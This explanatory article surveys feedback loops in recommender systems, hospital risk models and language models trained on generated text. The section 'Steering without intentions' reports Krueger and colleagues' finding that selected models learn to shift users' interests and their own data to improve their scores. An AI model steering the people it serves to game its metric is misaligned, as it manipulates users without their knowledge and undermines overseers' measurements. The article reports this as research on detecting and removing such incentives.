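An interest is strongly degenerate if it goes to one extreme and never returns. This happens if, in addition, no single exposure can change the interest by more than a fixed amount, and interests already far from the threshold move further away on average, by at least some minimum per exposure. An interest that has moved far enough out then has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it will eventually move that far out again and have another chance of staying away.

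If users react in this way, the recommender determines only how fast their interests become extreme. Jiang and colleagues point out that the only sure protection is to show each item a limited number of times. A site with a fixed catalogue would eventually run out of items to show, so it would need a steady supply of new ones.

A simulation with 100 items, five of which the system showed in each round, tested how fast a user's interests change under different recommenders. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Over 5,000 rounds, interests changed fastest under a recommender that knew which items reinforced interest most strongly. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly was second, followed by two standard methods that learn from clicks while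 trying out less familiar items. All four quickly narrowed to showing the same five items.

Interests drifted most slowly when the recommender showed items at random, but they still drifted. This is an echo chamber without a filter bubble, since the user saw every item equally often. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender with access to the user's interests, the drift sped up, because the noise led the recommender to items that were more reinforcing than those it had initially favoured. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

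Jiang and colleagues state that every interest in this simulation becomes extreme, but their formula implies this for only about half the items. For the other half, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, as when someone tires of a song, so the interest keeps moving back towards zero. It is hard to determine which reaction is more common among real users, because nobody can observe interests directly.

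### How much of the sameness comes from the loop?

Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one that had nothing to learn. Without any feedback loop, a recommender could still make users more alike than the ideal one would, because its model is crude or has little data. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, controlled for this by running two copies of the same matrix-factorization model. One trained on users' responses to its own recommendations, and the other on responses to items drawn at random. The second copy still recommended whatever it predicted users would like, so the difference between the two copies' results measures the effect of the loop.

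In a simulated environment that Krauth and colleagues built from MovieLens ratings, the loop made different users' recommendations more alike, as expected. In their re-creation of the environment Chaney's team had used, the loop made them less alike than training on random data did. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. The two studies measured slightly different things, since Chaney's team compared the items users chose and Krauth and colleagues compared the items the system recommended. But the result still weakens the case that the loop made Chaney's simulated users so alike.

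Krauth and colleagues also proposed a correction called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). It is a form of inverse-probability weighting, the method that can correct for uneven police patrols. Each response gets a weight that depends on how likely the system was to recommend that item to that user, given what it had learned by then. Ordinary weighting fails if a site never recommends the same item to a user twice, because the probability drops to zero after the first recommendation. CAFL instead uses the response from the round in which the site did recommend the item. This assumes that the user's tastes have not changed since then, so CAFL corrects for a filter bubble but not for an echo chamber.

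In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error on randomly chosen items from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier method reached 1.90. It made recommendations more diverse in the MovieLens environment and less diverse in the re-created one, each time bringing diversity closer to that of the copy trained on random data. A site therefore can't rely on more accurate predictions to show its users different things.

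### Individual and collective diversity

Each person's choices can become more varied while the whole population's choices become less varied, for example if customers with very different shopping lists all add the same few bestsellers. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found it in a simulation that started from real Amazon purchases. A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), examined whether it persists over time.

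The follow-up used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied the adoption rate from zero to 100 per cent. The adoption rate is the chance that a user takes the next item from the recommender's list of 20. Users who didn't take a recommendation chose from a set made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they had chosen before and 20 per cent unfamiliar ones.

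On the Amazon data, higher adoption generally concentrated demand. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, it was 0.71 at the end of the two years if nobody followed the recommendations, and 0.95 if everybody always did. In one example, coffee sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, while sales of electrical outlets were 86 per cent lower. With SpectralCF and two other recommenders, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between customers. On Last.fm, which has many more items per user, the overlap never rose by more than about 15 per cent.

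Individual diversity at the end of the two years rose with the adoption rate on Last.fm but varied little with it on Amazon. Within each simulation, however, diversity fell steadily each month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that feedback narrows individual consumption over time, and that the apparent gain in diversity comes from comparing only the end states.

Diversity fell in the simulation, but the recommender may not have caused it, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows any recommendation. A more likely cause is that simulated users draw four fifths of their candidates from popular items and their own past choices, which creates a feedback loop even without a recommender.

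The measure of individual diversity is also odd, because it covers only the items a person has already chosen. A customer who buys coffee ten times and batteries ten times has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most diverse score possible. One who buys coffee ten times and nine other items once each scores 0.43, which counts as less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their Last.fm results, where SpectralCF appeared to increase diversity mainly because users spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

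### A sleep campaign on a live video platform

In all these simulations, the researchers decided how users would react. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some studies of real platforms in which recommendations broadened individual choices and others in which recommendations narrowed them. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of Facebook which found that users' own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers.

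*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a field experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in the spring of 2022 to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep, and the platform randomly assigned a tenth of its users to the campaign. If one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the scores of the reminder videos until one appeared in that user's feed.

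Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the comparison group. The campaign group then used the app more, including late at night.

| Outcome, compared with other users | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on the app | +2.2% | about +1% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
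| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Time watching live streams | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Games, as a share of recommended videos | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Celebrity entertainment, same measure | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Books and reading, same measure | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These averages include the many users who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent among users who saw one because of the campaign. This percentage is misleading because it divides their extra viewing by the average user's viewing. About a third of the sample never opened the app at night that week, so people who saw a reminder probably already watched much more than average, which would make their own percentage increase smaller.

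Luo and colleagues explain the result by selective observation. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had no evidence that those users would enjoy them. The campaign forced it to show one. The users watched, and the recommender learned from their response and showed them more videos of related kinds after the campaign ended. On this account, the improved recommendations kept people awake.

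Some of the evidence supports this account. Live streams, which are outside the video feed, gained no viewers, so users had not just come to like the platform more. The types of video that gained most in the feed tended to have often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered, but this increase was spread across all types of video. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, we would expect the increase to be concentrated in related types.

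However, Luo and colleagues infer the recommender's update from changes in the feed. The share of games grew more than the share of celebrity videos, which is surprising if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. The feed may also have changed because the users were awake at different hours, since the platform scores videos partly by the time of day. The gain in celebrity videos appeared largest among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

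The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a brief campaign can backfire for weeks, but weaker evidence that retraining was the reason. The true effects may be somewhat larger than estimated because both groups used the same recommender, so anything it learned from the campaign group could also have changed the other group's feeds.

### Steering without intentions

A recommender can lead people to stay up late even if nobody at the platform wants them to. It can also come to influence its users systematically without anyone designing it to and without the model representing that goal. It is enough that influencing users lowers a model's measured error and that the selection process favors models with lower measured error.

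In the biased coin example, retraining settled on a slope of 0.25 and missed the optimal slope of 0.333 because it never tested a slope on the tosses that slope would produce. If a company instead deploys several slopes at once, each on its own coin, and keeps the one with the lowest error, it will choose 0.333, because each slope is now tested on tosses it has influenced. A website that tries several recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the most accurate one selects in the same way.

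Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early experimental demonstration of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for endogenous drift, which the algorithm itself causes. A model has an incentive to cause such drift whenever doing so would improve its score. Ordinary training may never respond to this incentive, in which case they call it hidden. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

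The change was population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, the model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But whenever the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting more than 0.5 raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 immediately and lowers error only in the next round. Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this, but models trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

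In another test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered the current round's score by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. Training rewarded only the current round's score, so the program should always have defected. It did so under ordinary training, but population-based training often led it to cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent selection.

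Even without selection among models, a simple method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that came with it, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The method usually repeats its last action, so when the program cooperated, it had mostly cooperated the time before as well and earned the bonus for that. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting in the program's records. This is confounding, as with the thriller and its audience, because the program's past behaviour affected both what it did next and how well that appeared to work.

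Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. A small neural network chose the top article for simulated readers of several types. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, so any recommender would cause some drift. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

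The extra drift appeared only among models more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, selection produced less drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy. A model apparently has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favour its influence on readers. The experiment shows that selection can have this effect, but the size of the effect depends on reactions the researchers wrote into the simulation.

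Accuracy is also a less worrying target than engagement. The Chinese video platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, and Luo and colleagues describe total engagement as its central business metric. If a company selects recommenders by how much people use the app, it will choose a version that makes users watch more, even if that version predicts their behaviour no better.

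Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from influencing an audience went to the next model. This nearly eliminated the problem in the prediction and cooperation tests, though some cooperation remained when populations were small and selection was very frequent. The method did not work well on the news site.

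One could instead penalize a recommender whenever its users' preferences change. Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing this penalty with removing the recommender's incentive to change preferences. Good arguments and new evidence also change people's preferences, so the penalty would give the recommender an incentive to withhold both.

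## Hospital risk models that change who is treated

A hospital risk model predicts a bad outcome, such as death or septic shock, so that doctors can act before it happens. If they treat the patient and the treatment works, the prediction turns out wrong, so the feedback is self-negating. The same hospital can also have self-fulfilling feedback if doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts that the patient will die, which makes the prediction more likely to turn out right.

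### A refused heart-lung machine

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital offers ECMO, a form of heart-lung machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and has serious complications, the hospital refuses it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The doctors follow the rule, and the patient dies. The same happens to other transplant patients. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, the new records contain no survivors from this group, and the predicted chance of survival falls to zero.

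The new prediction is accurate for patients who don't get ECMO, but doctors need to know how patients would do with it. If the machines improve until 30 per cent of these patients could survive, the hospital will never find out. If the group's predicted survival had been 11 per cent, it would have kept its access to ECMO, and the hospital would have seen the improvement in its records. A small error near the cut-off can therefore exclude a group from ECMO permanently.

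Challen, Denny and colleagues had already warned of this loop in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019). In their example, a system predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, doctors give them palliative instead of curative care, and the system learns from the resulting deaths.

Doctors' own prognoses can also change who is treated. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) examined 69 patients whose doctors withdrew life support after a cardiac arrest because they expected a poor neurological outcome. One patient was transferred, and the other 68 died in the hospital. The doctors may have been right every time, but no one can tell from these records. A model trained on such deaths may learn when doctors tend to stop treatment as well as how sick the patients were.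 *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) gives this warning about neurological intensive care. Testing the prognoses requires patients whose doctors continued life support. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied such patients at several centres in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*.

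### Alerts that erase their own evidence

An effective treatment is enough to create the self-negating loop. Suppose that in a hypothetical hospital, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain blood marker die under ordinary care, compared with 10 of every 100 without it. A model learns this difference and alerts doctors to patients with the marker, and early treatment cuts their deaths to 10 in 100. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, in which patients with the marker die no more often than those without it. The new model stops alerting doctors to these patients, so they no longer get early treatment and their deaths return to 40 in 100.

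The excess risk reappears in the data used for the next retraining, so the hospital alternates between the two models, like the lender whose outcomes jumped at a threshold. If it retrains once a year, there are 30 avoidable deaths per 100 patients with the marker every second year.

When doctors adjust treatment gradually, retraining can settle, but not necessarily at a good level of treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent with full treatment. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score, and a score of 30 per cent leads to half the full treatment. Half the treatment lowers the risk by 20 points, to 30 per cent, so the score is performatively stable. If the doctors had known the untreated risk, they would have given five sixths of the full treatment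 and reduced the risk to 17 per cent. The score settles at 30 per cent regardless of how dangerous the treatment is, so the amount of treatment doesn't reflect a balance of benefits and side effects.

Even a hospital's first model can contain this error, because doctors were treating patients before it existed. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Their model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients intensively. Sending them home based on this prediction would have deprived them of that care.

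### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) ran the main simulation of retraining in hospitals, using records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives their results for three scenarios.

| What the hospital does | Loss of performance |
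|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one to predict death | The new model loses 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent |

Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. Sensitivity is the share of deaths it predicts. The researchers held sensitivity at 90 per cent in the first scenario, according to HealthDay. Patients saved by treatment enter the records as survivors, although they looked as sick as patients who died. A model retrained on these records is worse at telling the two groups apart, so the hospital has to lower the alarm threshold to keep predicting 90 per cent of deaths. In a unit with 900 survivors, each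 drop of ten percentage points in specificity adds 90 false alarms.

In the second scenario, the first model also harms a second model that has never been in use, because preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths and so changes the second model's data. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in real records from King's College Hospital in London, where evaluations of new models can give paradoxical results when they ignore the warning systems already in use.

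In the third scenario, acting on one model's prediction makes the other model's prediction out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that the hospital would need fresh measurements, which can be expensive or impractical to get, before using the second prediction.

Any such simulation has to assume how often doctors follow the predictions and how well their treatments work, so it is better evidence that retraining can do damage than of how much damage to expect. Retraining can also help when the model didn't cause the changes in the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, over a simulated period from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. AUC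 is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who needs a bed gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Harmful models with a rising AUC

In Vaid's simulation, the models' predictions got worse, which a hospital could notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or improves. The paper studies a single deployment without retraining, so the harm comes entirely from the first change in treatment.

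They call a model harmful to a group of patients if that group does worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment because radiotherapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who would benefit.

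Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without it, the numbers are 60 and 20. The table compares this policy with the alerts from the earlier example, assuming 100 patients with the marker and 100 without.

| Policy | Deaths among 200 patients, before | Deaths, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
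|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alerts for patients with the marker | 50 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A hospital that judged both models by their AUC would keep the one that causes 20 deaths and withdraw the one that prevents 30. AUC rises in the first case because the gap between the two groups' survival has widened, and falls in the second because the alerts have closed that gap.

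Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's AUC cannot fall after deployment when doctors use the model to reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook and the treatment helps everyone at least a little. If everyone used to get the treatment, the patients who lose it are worse off, so the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling. Some doctors ration care this way. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past records, so a model that did well in a validation study can still cause this harm. In numerical experiments, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without unusually strong treatment effects.

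A change in AUC is informative if the earlier policy is known. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, the same rule could raise AUC by helping patients with slow-growing tumours, provided radiotherapy worked for them. But the theory covers only a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, whereas most hospitals were already treating only some patients.

### Calibration before and after deployment

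Hospitals also check whether a model is calibrated, which means, for example, that 40 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts for any patient.

Suppose the model gives one group a 40 per cent risk of death. If it is calibrated under both the old treatment policy and the new one, 40 per cent of the group die under each. Either the group's treatment has not changed, or changing it made no difference to deaths. In the alerts example, deaths fall from 40 to 10 per cent, so the original model necessarily becomes badly calibrated when the alerts succeed.

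The result is weaker when patients vary more, because two groups might share a score and a gain in one could cancel a loss in the other. Using a model can also improve an outcome it doesn't predict, for example by sparing patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't prolong their lives. The proof applies only to a fixed model. The retrained intensive-care model, which predicts no survivors, is well calibrated on its new data because the hospital fitted it to the deaths that followed its own refusals.

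Treatment also distorts simpler measures, such as the share of flagged patients who later have the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors can offer high-risk patients an early follow-up appointment. Suppose that 30 of 100 flagged patients would return without follow-up, that follow-up halves the risk, and that doctors arrange it for 80 of the 100, chosen at random. Then 12 of those 80 return, along with 6 of the other 20. The model appears to be right for 18 per cent of flagged patients instead of 30. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend assessing how well the model predicts under each treatment separately.

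### Predictions under a stated treatment policy

In the alerts example, both risks are correct, 40 per cent without the treatment and 10 per cent with it. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model used to guide treatment should state which treatment its predictions assume. Ideally, it would give each patient's risk with and without the treatment. Retraining on the new records would then update the treated risk but leave the untreated risk at 40 per cent, so the reason for the alerts would remain.

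Most models predict risk under current care, which is the risk if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the training data. British doctors use one such model, QRISK3, to decide who should take statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the study, so a low score may partly reflect treatment that similar patients later received.

Adding the treatment to the model as another input does not solve this. A New Zealand model called PREDICT includes whether a patient takes blood-pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it predicts a 15 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years if she takes the medication and 11 per cent if she doesn't. The prediction is higher with the medication because people who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, a risk factor the model leaves out. The difference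 is therefore no reason for her to stop taking it.

Training only on treated patients causes a different problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prediction models for ECMO, all of which included only patients who had received it. The stated main aim of eleven of the studies was to help decide who should start ECMO. But doctors had chosen the patients in these studies, who may differ in unrecorded ways from those they turned down.

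A randomized trial avoids these problems because it assigns the treatment at random, but many trials are too small or too selective to support predictions for every kind of patient. With ordinary records, researchers can use inverse-probability weighting, as with uneven police patrols. This works only if the records contain every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Weighting also can't show how a treatment would work for patients who never receive it, such as those below a strict 10 per cent cut-off for ECMO.

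Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected, which would at least identify the records that need correction. But a doctor often cannot say how much a score influenced a decision. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that the hospital also cannot simply retrain on patients who had a score but no treatment. Doctors probably had reasons for leaving those patients untreated.

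### Withholding scores from some patients

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose keeping a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom doctors receive no risk scores. These patients get ordinary care, and the hospital retrains the model only on their records. In the alerts example, a hospital with 1,000 marker patients a year could hold out 100 of them. About 40 would die, so the retrained model would still learn the 40 per cent risk and keep alerting doctors to the other 900. Of those 900, 90 would die, bringing the total to 130 deaths a year, compared with an average of 250 at a hospital that alternates between the two models. But 30 of the 130 deaths would occur because the hospital withheld alerts for the hold-out patients.

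If nothing else changed, the hospital could have even fewer deaths, 100 a year, by never retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that risks also drift for outside reasons, so an old model becomes less accurate. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from using hold-out sets grows roughly as N^(2/3) for a population of N patients, while the harm from a method that leaves a lasting error in the scores grows in proportion to N. If the population is 1,000 times as large, the harm is about 100 times as great with hold-out sets and 1,000 times as great with the other method. They conclude that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use a hold-out set.

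One objection to hold-out sets is that doctors owe each patient the best care available, whatever future patients might gain. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss this objection in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. An ordinary trial can randomize patients because doctors don't know which treatment is better, but a hold-out set withholds a score that doctors already believe is helpful. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, which would bias the new model.

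Chislett and colleagues think that whether it is defensible to have a hold-out set, a group of patients who go without scores, depends on the model. They consider it defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. Family doctors see its scores alongside much other information, and going without a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model, from an American maker of medical-records software, updates its predictions every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need life-saving treatment. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Feedback is also likely to be strongest when a prediction leads to life-saving treatment, so the models that most need a hold-out set are the ones for which it is hardest to justify.

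This objection is weaker when nobody has shown that the model helps. In the radiotherapy example, held-out patients would have been better off. Chislett and colleagues accept that doctors may be genuinely uncertain whether a model helps when it is first deployed, which makes that the easiest time to set up a comparison group. A health service could also hold out whole practices or hospitals. Patients in the same place would then receive the same care, but care would differ between areas.

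### Thresholds and trials

Another method withholds treatment only from patients whom the treatment rule already excludes. If a hospital treats everyone with a score above 10 per cent, patients at 10.1 and 9.9 per cent are nearly alike except for their treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the treatment's effect. Retraining complicates the comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues solve this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) by calculating what score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores.

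In a test of the method, a simulated programme referred patients to preventive heart care and adjusted its threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30 per cent. The estimated effect of a referral was a 24.0 percentage point rise in attendance, close to the true figure of 24.7. The method requires a strictly applied rule, but doctors usually have discretion. It also measures the effect only near the threshold, so it gives little information about the patients at highest risk.

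Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test. Researchers randomly assign which doctors or wards get the model, then compare patient outcomes rather than the model's predictive performance. Rossetti and colleagues (2024) showed that such a trial is feasible by running one on a live warning system, reported in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. But trials are slow and expensive, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. A trial of one version also doesn't show what effect the next retrained version will have.

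### Evidence from live systems

Published studies from live hospitals cover separate steps of the feedback loop, but none appears to have followed a working model through several retrainings and compared it with one trained on patients whose treatment the model had not influenced. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that most research on drift uses research datasets rather than models in daily use.

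The clearest evidence that alerts can change outcomes comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reviews a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. Quick responses were not randomly assigned, so other differences in care may explain part of this gap. If the effect is real, a model retrained on these patients would underestimate how dangerous untreated sepsis is.

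The Epic model may already have gone through such a loop. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, while the second, released in November 2022, trains on local data. A hospital that acted on the first version's alerts may therefore have trained the second on patients affected by those alerts. The effect may be small, because doctors often ignored the alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of them in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

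The effect would be hard to see in the model's accuracy. *When the algorithm passes the test* also reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but only 63 per cent when researchers used data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent when they used data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's measured accuracy came from signs that doctors were already worried. Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the model in 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 counting every prediction. This difference is much larger than the change from retraining in the emergency-admissions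 simulation.

Mount Sinai avoids part of the problem by training a live model on doctors' judgments. The model predicts which patients will deteriorate, and intensive-care doctors visit the 15 with the highest scores every day. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* explains that the hospital retrains the model using the doctors' assessments as the correct answers. Successful treatment doesn't erase the evidence of risk in an assessment made beforehand. But if the hospital collects no assessments of patients with lower scores, it has replaced self-negating feedback with selective observation, and it will not learn about the sick patients the model misses.

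## Language models trained on text and ratings that earlier models shaped

Mount Sinai can choose what goes into its training records, but language model developers have less control because they gather much of their training text from the web, where people post text that earlier models wrote. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, and writes by repeatedly choosing one from its predictions. When its output reaches the web, its successor learns partly from those predictions.

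Developers also learn from how people use their models. Users rate answers, choose between two versions and type new prompts, and what they do depends on the model they are using. Generated text can crowd rare words and facts out of the training data, while ratings can reward answers that please users at first but serve them badly later.

### A die that loses its faces

Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and builds a model that gives each face a probability equal to its share of the rolls. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one face never came up, and the model gives any such face a probability of zero. If each later model learns only from ten rolls simulated by the one before it, a missing face can never return, and others may disappear. Eventually every roll shows the same face, which at the outset is equally likely to be any of the six.

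Suppose a model of a die is fitted to ten rolls of the real die, and each later model is fitted to ten rolls generated by the model before it. Two rolls of the real die differ 83 per cent of the time. Each new model lowers that figure by a tenth on average, to 75 per cent for the first model and 29 per cent for the tenth. With 1,000 rolls per model, the reduction is only a thousandth each time. But text has far more than six possibilities, many of them rare, and the rare ones tend to disappear first. A phrase that makes up a thousandth of all phrases has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

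Researchers call this model collapse, a term they use for several kinds of damage. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the loss of rare items and variety, larger prediction errors, and the loss of skills. Sampling is only one of the causes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes two others. A model may be too simple to represent the true pattern, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Both errors enter the text that the next model learns from.

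In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. According to *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, the output was noticeably uniform by the fifth or sixth generation and rare words had largely disappeared, although the models still worked.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, measured variety and correctness separately by training models on logical expressions, whose correctness a computer can check. The models kept producing correct expressions, but the expressions became less varied, which a test of correctness alone would have missed. The decline in variety depended on how much of the training data was model-generated. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

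### Keeping the real data

In the die example, each set of ten rolls replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this is unrealistic, since developers keep their old data. They found that keeping the real data and adding the generated data to it prevents collapse.

In the die example, suppose the ten real rolls stay in the pool and each model adds ten simulated ones. Then no face that came up in the real rolls can disappear. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its chance variations matter less. On average, the chance that two rolls differ never falls below 70 per cent, however many models follow. Like the urn for police patrols, the pool eventually settles, but not necessarily at the right proportions, and a face missing from the ten real rolls stays missing.

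Only new rolls of the real die can bring back a missing face. If each model instead learns from nine simulated rolls and one fresh roll of the real die, a missing face returns after six rounds on average, though it may vanish again. The chance that two simulated rolls differ then settles at about 54 per cent on average. Keeping a tenth of the data fresh therefore prevents total collapse but leaves much less variety than the real die.

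### Hardt's condition for mixtures of real and generated text

Hardt treats real text as the stable signal and generated text as the model's own influence on its training data. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so a newly trained model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training text. If a fraction λ of that text is generated, then for any given preceding words, each round of retraining multiplies by λ the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and the real ones.

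Suppose a certain word follows a certain phrase 1 per cent of the time in real text, but the first model gives it a probability of zero. If a tenth of each round's training text is real and the rest comes from the previous model, the second model gives the word a probability of 0.1 per cent and the third 0.19 per cent. After 22 rounds the probability is 0.9 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the video site, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

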